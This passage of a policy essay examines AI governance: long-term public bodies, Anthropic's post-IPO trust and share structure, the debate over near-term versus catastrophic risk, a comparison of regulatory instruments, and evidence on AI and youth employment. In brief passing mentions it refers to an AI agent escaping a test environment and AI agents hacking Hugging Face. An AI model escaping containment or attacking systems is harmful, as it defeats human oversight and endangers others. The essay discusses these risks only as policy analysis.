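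John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that bodies with decisive powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. That fits Israel fairly well, but the Office of Technology Assessment could only give advice, and Congress still closed it after the Republicans won control in 1994. A weak body may provoke less opposition, but it also has fewer defenders when politicians want to save money.

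A 2015 Welsh law requires dozens of public bodies, including the Welsh government, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Future Generations Commissioner can review their work and publish recommendations, which the bodies may reject if they explain why. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a planned motorway around Newport that a planning inspector had supported and the commissioner had opposed. The commissioner's arguments may have influenced him, but he also gave the cost as a reason, so it is unclear whether the motorway would have gone ahead without the law.

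Official reviews have been mixed. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2020 that public bodies could give examples of changed behaviour but still had much to improve. A committee of the Welsh parliament found in 2021 that they had not done enough to change their culture, and partly blamed short-term government funding. In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the law had improved some decisions but was not producing the intended system-wide change. The law's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Labour led the Welsh government throughout its first ten years, whereas the bodies in Israel, Hungary and Washington all lost their place after elections changed who was in power.

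### A trust, seven founders and a stock market

Companies can face similar pressure from investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its initial public offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the offering on 26 October, describes how the company hopes to keep its mission despite such pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people its work affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

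Two special shares, neither with any claim on profits, control the election of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company, holds one and elects four directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, so they would lose to the founders even if they all voted together. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

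Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to use the share. Today that takes four people, but if only three founders were left, two could decide general votes at a company that KSL, in *Who controls powerful AI?*, expected to be worth $1.5 trillion.

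The trust is weaker than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the four seats and let employees vote instead. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could therefore each be sure of three seats, and employees would decide the seventh.

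The trust's share has no expiry date, but other people can change the trust's powers. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a rule letting a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time as the technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Shortly before the sale, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects the mission much better against outside investors than against the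 people who run the company.

Special shares also don't free a company from its financial commitments. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and that $70.7 billion of this falls due within twelve months of September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. It will need enormous revenue to pay for the rest, and any director who wants to delay a profitable model will have to consider that need, no matter who appointed them.

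On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted for it left. An outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the episode did not directly test whether a board could stop a dangerous product. It did show that directors can't easily use a power that the staff won't accept. Anthropic's employee vote at least gives the staff a defined role before a dispute begins.

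Since 2025, OpenAI's safety committee has had explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, though the chief executive normally makes the release decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). It is less clear who has the last word at Anthropic. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board.

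### Is this kind of protection democratic?

Supporters of long-term bodies can argue that ordinary elections already leave out most of the people a decision affects. Someone born in 2080 can't vote against a government that, in 2030, made itself impossible to remove. A body that protects future voters' ability to change course would help democracy last, much as a constitutional court does when it stops a majority from cancelling the next election.

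Critics can reply that nobody knows what people in 2080 will want, so a commissioner who claims to represent them is presenting a personal opinion. Industries and campaign groups would also try to influence who got the job. The upper house that John and MacAskill propose is the hardest to defend, because its members could block any law and voters could not remove them. Even if a constitution protected everyone's basic rights, the house would still have to decide how much economic growth to give up for safety.

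The criticism applies less to bodies that an elected parliament can overrule or abolish. The Israeli commission was accountable in this way, and its closure was a democratic decision even if it was a mistake. A temporary delay is also easier to justify than a permanent veto, because it gives voters time to hear the objection and leaves the decision to their representatives.

Anthropic's trust raises a different problem, since it acts for humanity but its trustees choose their own successors. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Frazier called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character. Its defenders can fairly reply that the public had no vote at Anthropic before the trust existed, and that without it the founders and investors would have more power. The trust is therefore a reasonable way to run a company but a poor substitute for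 law, so governments would still have to set the rules for decisions that affect everyone.

### Advice, delay, veto and appointment

Advice has the clearest results, perhaps because people have tried it most. The synthetic fuel studies have an estimated value, and the Irish assembly led to a vote that changed the constitution. In both cases politicians could have ignored the advice. The Welsh duty to explain a refusal puts a little more pressure on politicians, since it makes ignoring advice more embarrassing.

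The Israeli body's power to delay bills annoyed legislators, but nobody has shown how many laws it improved. None of the four public bodies had a veto over legislation, so their history can't show how well one would work. A veto may also have an effect even if nobody uses it. If OpenAI's managers expect the safety committee to reject a model, they may never propose releasing it, and outsiders would not learn why.

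The best evidence for protected appointments comes from central banks, whose governors often serve long terms and don't take orders from ministers. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that inflation since the 1950s had been lower in rich countries with more independent central banks, and that growth had not clearly suffered. Part of this link may come from voters who disliked inflation and therefore supported independence. The public can also check a central bank's results in the monthly inflation figures, while Anthropic's trust has no comparable measure of the long-term benefit of humanity. A protected AI body would be easier to judge if it had a narrower task, such as deciding whether a laboratory's containment is good enough for the next test.

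## Do near-term and long-term efforts compete or help each other?

An agency that checks how AI laboratories contain their experiments needs money, experts and legal authority. A government could spend the same money investigating unfair hiring software, and some critics think talk of future catastrophe is one reason it doesn't. Others complain that disputes over today's products leave too little time to prepare for far more dangerous systems.

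### The two charges

In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development and warned of an existential risk. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard wrote that the warnings came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. A few days earlier, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) had argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse.

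Critics said much the same in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Mark Riedl warned that research money and attention were limited. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson suggested that the statement was really meant to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. The journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a milder criticism. It takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance.

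These critics claim that the public might worry less about present harms, that work on those harms might lose funding, and that companies might escape regulation. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

The opposite charge is that people use present harms as a reason to put off preparing for worse ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* faults Narayanan and Kapoor for treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, once answered a question about surveillance by saying that such issues wouldn't matter if everyone were extinct. On the left, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) criticises people who dismiss the warnings as free advertising for technology companies, and calls for unions and regulators to confront the dangers together.

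In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and loss of privacy. People in AI safety, which focuses on the risk of losing control of very capable systems, rarely objected to the ethicists' work. Häggström had expected the two sides to accuse each other equally. He belongs mostly to the safety side, so this is partly a report on friends and colleagues, but one of his quotations supports him. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias, and added that bias was happening now and needed urgent action. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes the comparison as evidence of indifference in AI safety but omits Hinton's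 statement that bias needed urgent action.

### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about bias?

The best test of the claim about public concern is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

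The frightening headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The equivalent rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was statistically uncertain. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

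One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest study found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction, so *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing them as proof that the claim "simply is not true".

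Their design also limits what they could find. Survey respondents can give every danger the top rating, so their answers don't capture the trade-offs a government faces when it divides a budget among agencies. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being exposed to months of coverage. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention.

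Drawing attention to present harms may also help efforts to prevent future ones. According to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their team works for advocacy and campaign organisations, so it has practical reasons to find out which messages work. If the team is right, a campaigner who cares only about extinction still has a reason to talk about unemployment.

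### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9% both. They then drew a network connecting people who had written a paper together.

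In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of five co-authorships from a safety researcher reached 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the link is fragile. But that is only slightly more than the 52.9% found with random labels, and most scientific networks depend on a few very productive people. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network used terms from both fields in their papers, so the separation is far from complete.

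More importantly, groups can work apart without competing. Heart surgeons and dentists seldom write papers together, but they don't take each other's patients. The study counts co-authors of conference papers. It has no data on budgets, and it leaves out journals, company reports and the actions of legislators.

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro come closer to measuring competition because they counted each field's share of 69,290 conference papers. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety's growth therefore did not reduce ethics' share of published research, although ethics might have grown faster without it. Silva and Oduro draw a harsher conclusion from the papers' content. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 11% mention a harm to people or social groups, compared with 78%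 of ethics papers, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly due to their definitions, which usually put social bias under ethics. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt with controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so fear of catastrophe has hardly taken over research at these conferences.

### Money and parliamentary time

Häggström explains that whether one cause takes resources from another depends on whether the total is fixed. Suppose a parliament spends 20 hours on safety and 80 on ethics. If safety's time doubles to 40 hours and the total stays at 100, ethics loses 20 hours. But if alarm about AI leads parliament to spend 130 hours on the subject, ethics gains 10 hours.

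Häggström cites an early study by Erich Grunewald, which found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after that spring's warnings. The warnings may explain little of this increase, because ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and would have drawn attention to every problem with AI. Still, the increase makes it unlikely that the warnings caused a large loss of attention or resources for AI ethics.

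Legislative time is probably the scarcest resource. In September 2026, for example, while AI executives were warning of disaster, US House leaders scheduled a vote on who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, noted that Congress had already written the antitrust bill that the laboratories wanted, but that this bill was not getting a vote. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the electricity measure as relatively toothless and as the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the November elections.

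Disagreement about whether to regulate seems to have mattered more in this case than a shortage of time, although at first a present concern appeared to have pushed out a future one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said on television that he opposed a moratorium and that companies were responsible for making AI safe, so dropping the electricity legislation would probably not have produced a safety law. The warnings about extinction also did not stop Congress from considering people's electricity bills.

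Critics have a stronger case about what companies promise to do. Silva and Oduro point out that most frontier safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not one that requires a company to act when its model treats racial groups differently. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Other companies may have no rule that requires them to fix such a fault before release. But this doesn't show that anyone would have written a threshold for discrimination if nobody had worried about catastrophe, and laws against discrimination apply regardless of the frameworks.

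### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people working on near-term and long-term concerns could use each other's work. They say those concerned with the long term should pay attention to the short term, because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could change what happens later. People working on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. A regulator of hiring software, for example, would want to know whether AI agents might soon interview candidates too. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) connects near-term and long-term concerns more closely, through a model of catastrophe in which present harms make each other worse, similar to Kasirzadeh's accumulative model.

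Stix and Maas wanted the two sides to cooperate even if neither persuaded the other. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. Governments used this method for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because they could agree on a list of rights but not on a philosophy to justify it. It suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and nobody expects to settle the underlying argument soon. Stix and Maas suggested using it for rules on publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation and systems that manipulate what citizens see.

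One historical argument for cooperation is that divided experts lose influence. In 2003, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology left people with a caricature of the field. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, won over officials and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. A few selected cases can't prove the rule, but a minister who hears two groups of experts attack each other could plausibly feel free to ignore both.

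Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. They also warn that it may end the discussion before the two sides find a policy both would have liked better. In their view, the worst result is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything.

In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks both borrow the methods companies use to manage risk. They would chart each risk by its likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which it can't emit so much carbon. A sensible board would let the executives responsible for each problem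 raise their concerns. Sætra and Danaher want the response to each risk to be in proportion to its size, and the responses to fit together.

Their proposal works best for people who accept that the question is how large each risk is. Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI differ so widely that two honest people could put that risk at opposite ends of the chart. Some critics reject the exercise because they think that treating extinction as something to calculate already gives power to the wrong people. The linguist Emily Bender has said that those who warn of extinction are "not natural allies". Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would fill in a chart, and suggest separating the question of how serious a risk is from the question of who gains when people talk about it. That at least lets someone distrust Altman's motives and still ask whether the warning is true.

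### One reporting rule, two sets of reasons

People can agree on incident reporting without sharing the same reasons for it. For example, a law could require AI companies to report serious failures to a public office within three days. One report might concern hiring software that rejected applicants with foreign names, and another might concern an AI agent that got out of a test environment.

| Part of the rule | Reason from present harm | Reason from future catastrophe |
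|---|---|---|
| **Report serious failures quickly** | Victims can learn what happened and claim compensation | Officials can see faults that would be worse in a stronger model |
| **Include failures in private tests** | Companies can fix a fault before customers meet it | A dangerous system may do its damage before release |
| **Let outsiders investigate** | Companies have a reason to play down discrimination | Companies have a reason to play down loss of control |
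| **Publish the reports** | Journalists and victims can check them | Publication warns other laboratories, but details may help attackers |

Both sides could vote for the first three parts without discussing whether superintelligence is possible. They would probably disagree about the fourth. The office could publish a summary and keep the technical details confidential.

A serious failure is harder to define. The EU's AI Act includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which can include discrimination, whereas California's SB 53 focuses on incidents related to catastrophic risk. A coalition that agreed on "incident reporting" without defining an incident could end up with California's definition, and half its members would get nothing they wanted.

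Passing the law also doesn't settle how to run the office. If ten investigators receive 500 reports of unfair decisions and five of escaped agents, somebody has to decide how many investigators to assign to the five. The argument about priorities then becomes one about staffing, which may be easier to have because the investigators would be comparing actual cases.

### Conflicts that remain

Some policies reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. Publishing a model's weights lets any university test it for bias, and lets a hospital in a poor country run it without depending on an American company. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Reddel's bachelor's thesis, *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, treats openness as a point where the two camps clash and tries to reconcile them by asking how early choices restrict later ones. That approach favours some delay for the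 most capable models, because publication is irreversible, but the hospital would still have to wait or pay. The camps are also divided internally, since people who fear a permanent concentration of power have a long-term reason to want models widely available.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy, and better software can reduce the conflict but not remove it. Suppose a chatbot company scans a billion conversations for attempts to make a biological weapon, and one in a million is a real attempt. A program that catches 99% of real attempts and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand would find 990 attempts and flag about a million innocent conversations. For every dangerous user, staff would read the private messages of roughly a thousand others. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the danger is very rare. A second automatic check could greatly reduce the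 number of innocent people whose messages are read. Even so, someone who thinks that one missed attempt could kill millions will accept many more false alarms than someone who fears that governments will use the same scanner against protesters. Inspecting large data centres intrudes on privacy much less, because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's conversations.

Filters can also harm the people whom ethics researchers try to protect. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which toxic-language filters treated speakers of African American English unfairly. Training filters on better examples may improve both safety and fairness, but once better examples stop helping, making a filter stricter blocks more of the innocent requests along with more of the dangerous ones.

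In such cases each side has to give something up. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues that people who really believe in catastrophic risk should compromise on their preferred policies to reduce it. The same reasoning applies to critics who need the other side's votes. One possible bargain would allow open release of weaker models, restrict the strongest, and give independent researchers a legal right to test the restricted models for discrimination.

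## Which instruments suit which time horizon?

Even with a bargain like that, a parliament would have to decide which parts to pass first. It could write a reporting rule this year and repeal it next year. A treaty with inspections might take ten years to negotiate, and leaving it could restart the race it had stopped. Governments therefore have to choose instruments whose speed and permanence match those of the harm.

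### Eleven instruments compared

The table draws on the laws, proposals and cases described earlier, and its scores are judgments that others could reasonably dispute. Lead times are rough estimates for a country starting from nothing. "Information needed" is how much a government must know about future AI before the instrument is likely to do more good than harm. "Useful life" is how long the instrument works before it needs to be replaced or heavily revised. A dagger (†) marks a score that experts dispute.

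| | Lead time | Information needed | Reversal | Useful life | Prevents or builds | When to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | Under 1 year | Low | Easy | Decades | Both | Now |
| **Public testing institute** | 1–3 years | Low | Easy | While funded | Builds | Now |
| **Containment rules for laboratories** | About 1 year | Some | Easy | 1–2 years | Prevents | Now |
| **Backup power and other adaptation** | 1–10 years | Low | Easy | Decades | Both | Now |
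| **Income support** | Under 1 year | Low | Fairly easy | While funded | Builds | Now |
| **Liability** | 2–5 years | Some† | Fairly easy | Decades | Prevents | Now, for limited harms |
| **Licensing** | 3–5 years | High† | Fairly hard | 2–5 years | Prevents | Prepare |
| **Limits on computing power** | 2–4 years | High† | Fairly easy | 2–5 years | Prevents | Prepare |
| **Public wealth fund** | 2–5 years | High† | Fairly easy | Decades | Builds | Prepare |
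| **Treaty with inspections** | 5–10 years† | High | Hard | Decades | Prevents | Prepare |
| **Pause on training or release** | Weeks to months | High† | Easy | Months | Prevents | Hold for a trigger |

The last column follows from the others. A government can start now with any instrument that needs little or some information and is at least fairly easy to reverse. If an instrument needs a lot of information, when to act depends on its lead time. A slow one needs preparation now, because it will be too late to begin once the evidence is clear. A fast one can wait for a trigger, as long as somebody has already drafted the law and decided who will enforce it.

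Preparing means doing the part of the work that takes few resources and can be reversed. For licensing, this means developing safety tests and training people to run them. For a treaty, it means starting talks and finding out whether inspectors can tell what a data centre is being used for.

Most of the daggers mark disputes about whether governments already know enough to act. Aguirre would require licences immediately and Miotti would prohibit superintelligence now, so both would score the information needed for those measures much lower. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such limits and might never use them. The disagreement on liability is about how far developers can foresee what others will do with their models.

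Scoring the instruments separately also hides how much they depend on one another. A licensing authority can't refuse a licence on good grounds until a testing institute can show that a model is dangerous, and a trigger for a pause needs the same tests. This is another reason to fund the institute first.

### What European experts want and what they expect

Ojanen and colleagues' survey of European experts, published in December 2025, provides a partial check on the table. A Delphi study questions experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers, usually to reach a consensus. This survey was a Policy Delphi, which uses the rounds to bring out disagreements about policy. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered in April and May 2024 and 19 in May and June, with 12 answering in both rounds.

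In the first round, the experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, on scales from one to five. These are some of the average scores:

| Development | Likely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong global instruments for governing AI exist by the end of the decade** | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| **The EU creates citizen panels or similar bodies on AI** | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| **The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years** | 3.2 | 3.9 |
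| **Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models within a few years** | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| **AI develops too fast for governments over the next ten years** | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The experts rated all four policies as more desirable than likely. The gap was widest for global governance, which 86% considered desirable and only 28% considered likely. This supports the long lead time in the table and suggests that governments should have domestic rules ready in case the treaty is never agreed. The gap was smallest for restrictions on larger models, partly because the panel was divided, with about 48% considering them desirable and 24% undesirable.

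The second round covered particular policies. Four-fifths of the experts rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. A smaller majority, 58%, agreed that the EU should regulate computing power and chips, while 21% disagreed. That majority fell just short of the 60% that Ojanen and colleagues required for even a low level of consensus. The panel was more united in supporting public digital infrastructure for AI, such as shared computing power, which scored 4.4 out of five. Helping Europe to grow its own large AI companies scored 2.8. One academic wanted a European research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with €100 billion over ten years.

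The experts also rated six ways to keep the EU's AI rules useful as technology changes. They rated adequate resources for enforcement highest, with two-thirds calling this very important, and regulatory sandboxes lowest.

These results deserve only moderate weight. Only three of the 29 experts came from industry, which may explain some of the panel's confidence in formal regulation. All 29 answered two years before AI agents hacked Hugging Face. They also didn't have to choose between instruments when rating them. When they had to rank five aims of AI governance, citizen participation came last, although citizen panels had scored 4.1 for desirability.

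### Measuring what a policy emphasises

A parliament usually has to compare whole bills, and a single bill may contain several instruments. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe software for this, which scores a policy's text on five subjects: safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Each subject has a list of weighted items. Under safety, for example, required testing counts for 25% of the score and whistleblower protection for 10%.

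The software divides a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. It converts each passage and each item's definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar the lists are. For each item, it keeps the score of the most similar passage. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 specialists to refine the items and developed the method on 91 policies. For 73 of these, the highest-scoring subject was the one under which the researchers had filed the policy. They then tested the method on 883 American government documents.

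Most policies scored well on several subjects. The EU's AI Act, for example, scored 61 for safety and 53 for national security. Carvão and colleagues conclude that AI laws usually pursue several aims at once. They also found that some commercial chatbots gave more extreme scores than the new software. Two gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for competition and almost nothing for industrial policy, whereas the new software gave it 50 and 39. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to push all scores towards the middle, so this difference doesn't prove that the software understands the law better.

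The software measures how much a policy's text deals with a subject, so it can't distinguish a rule that requires safety testing from one that exempts companies from testing. It also doesn't estimate whether a policy will work, how long it will take or how easily a later government could undo it. Several of the specialists warned that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement, and one suggested adding enforcement to every list. A legislator could use the software to find which of several hundred bills deal with testing, but would still need a comparison like the one in the table of instruments.

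Carvão and colleagues' most useful advice is to publish the weight given to each criterion, because small changes in the weights can reverse a result. Suppose an official scores licensing 8 out of 10 for preventing harm and 2 for ease of reversal, and scores incident reporting 4 and 9. With equal weights, reporting scores higher, by 6.5 to 5. If prevention counts for 80% of the total, licensing does, by 6.8 to 5. Two officials could agree on every score and still choose different instruments because one is more afraid of catastrophe and the other of an overly powerful government.

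### The mixed evidence on jobs

Employment is a good test of the table because AI may have one effect on it this year, another within a decade and a third that is permanent.

The clearest sign of a present effect comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide job loss linked to AI up to June 2026, but they found a growing employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks it can most easily do or assist, these workers' employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

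The 19% shortfall measures employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the others. Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Part of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of it. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely.

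French evidence is similar but milder. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

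In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs that AI might replace. Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). For people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in the low-exposure jobs and from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs AI might replace. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic as other influences. The Bank of Canada, by contrast, found that finding work had become harder for people in highly exposed occupations, relative to those in less exposed ones.

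These studies measure different things, so they contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. The American and French studies and the Bank of Canada all found that the change came mainly through hiring, with no comparable rise in dismissals. Nobody can yet say what the total effect on employment will be, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) from DG Trésor, the French treasury.

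### Three horizons for jobs

Income support suits present effects because nobody has to settle the cause before paying it. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job needs money for rent whether the reason is AI, tariffs or the end of a hiring boom. But ordinary unemployment insurance usually pays people who have worked and then lost a job, and the evidence points to young people who weren't hired, so support for them can't depend on a long work record. Paying 75,000 young people €600 a month for a year would cost France €540 million. Fewer may need it, since some who miss a permanent contract find temporary work.

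Paying employers to take on beginners may be even more useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations based on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment grew in occupations based on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A retraining course that teaches more textbook knowledge could therefore prepare people for the work that AI does best. A problem that seems limited in 2026 could also have effects lasting decades, because if firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will have 15 years' experience in 2041.

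Monitoring should start at the same time, because it will show whether stronger policies are necessary. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab plans to update Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main results every month. Governments should follow several indicators, since a single one could mislead them. A rule triggered when the American gap reached 15% would have taken effect in 2025, but a similar rule based on Canadian hiring rates would not have taken effect, because the less exposed jobs did worse.

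Wider displacement would also threaten the public revenue that pays for support. Suppose a country produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners, and it taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits, or 24. If AI reduces the workers' share to 40, revenue falls to 21, with 12 from wages and 9 from profits, just as more people need help. Output would have to grow by about 14% to make up the difference. The government could instead restore revenue to 24 by raising the tax on profits to 20%, provided companies didn't move their profits abroad.

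Wage insurance could also replace part of the income people lose when they move to a lower-paid job. Someone who loses a job paying €40,000 a year and takes one paying €28,000 might receive half the difference, €6,000 a year, for two years. This would help people who can still find work at lower pay, but not those whom no employer would hire at any wage.

These reforms belong in the "prepare" group. Genre and Parpais, who reported on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. A large tax reform takes about that long. Legislators could write the reform now and have parts of it begin automatically. The United States already does this with unemployment benefits, which last longer in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level. A sensible trigger for AI would be a fall in the employment of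 experienced workers in exposed occupations, because it would show that the problem had spread beyond beginners.

A lasting fall in the value of labour would need a different remedy, because insurance and retraining both assume that people will return to well-paid work. Public ownership of AI companies gives citizens an income that doesn't depend on their wages, but it would do little for them today. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the values of $850 billion and $1.5 trillion given earlier, would be worth about $1.2 trillion. If a fund paid out 4% of that annually, each of the 340 million people in the United States would receive about $140 a year.

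If the companies became 20 times as valuable, the payment would be about $2,800. They would probably reach such values only if AI were doing a large share of the world's work, so the fund would pay the most when people most needed the money. As with insurance, a government has to buy in before the loss occurs. If it waited until wages had collapsed, it would have to buy the shares at the higher price or take them from companies that had become much more powerful, and by then its citizens might have little bargaining power.

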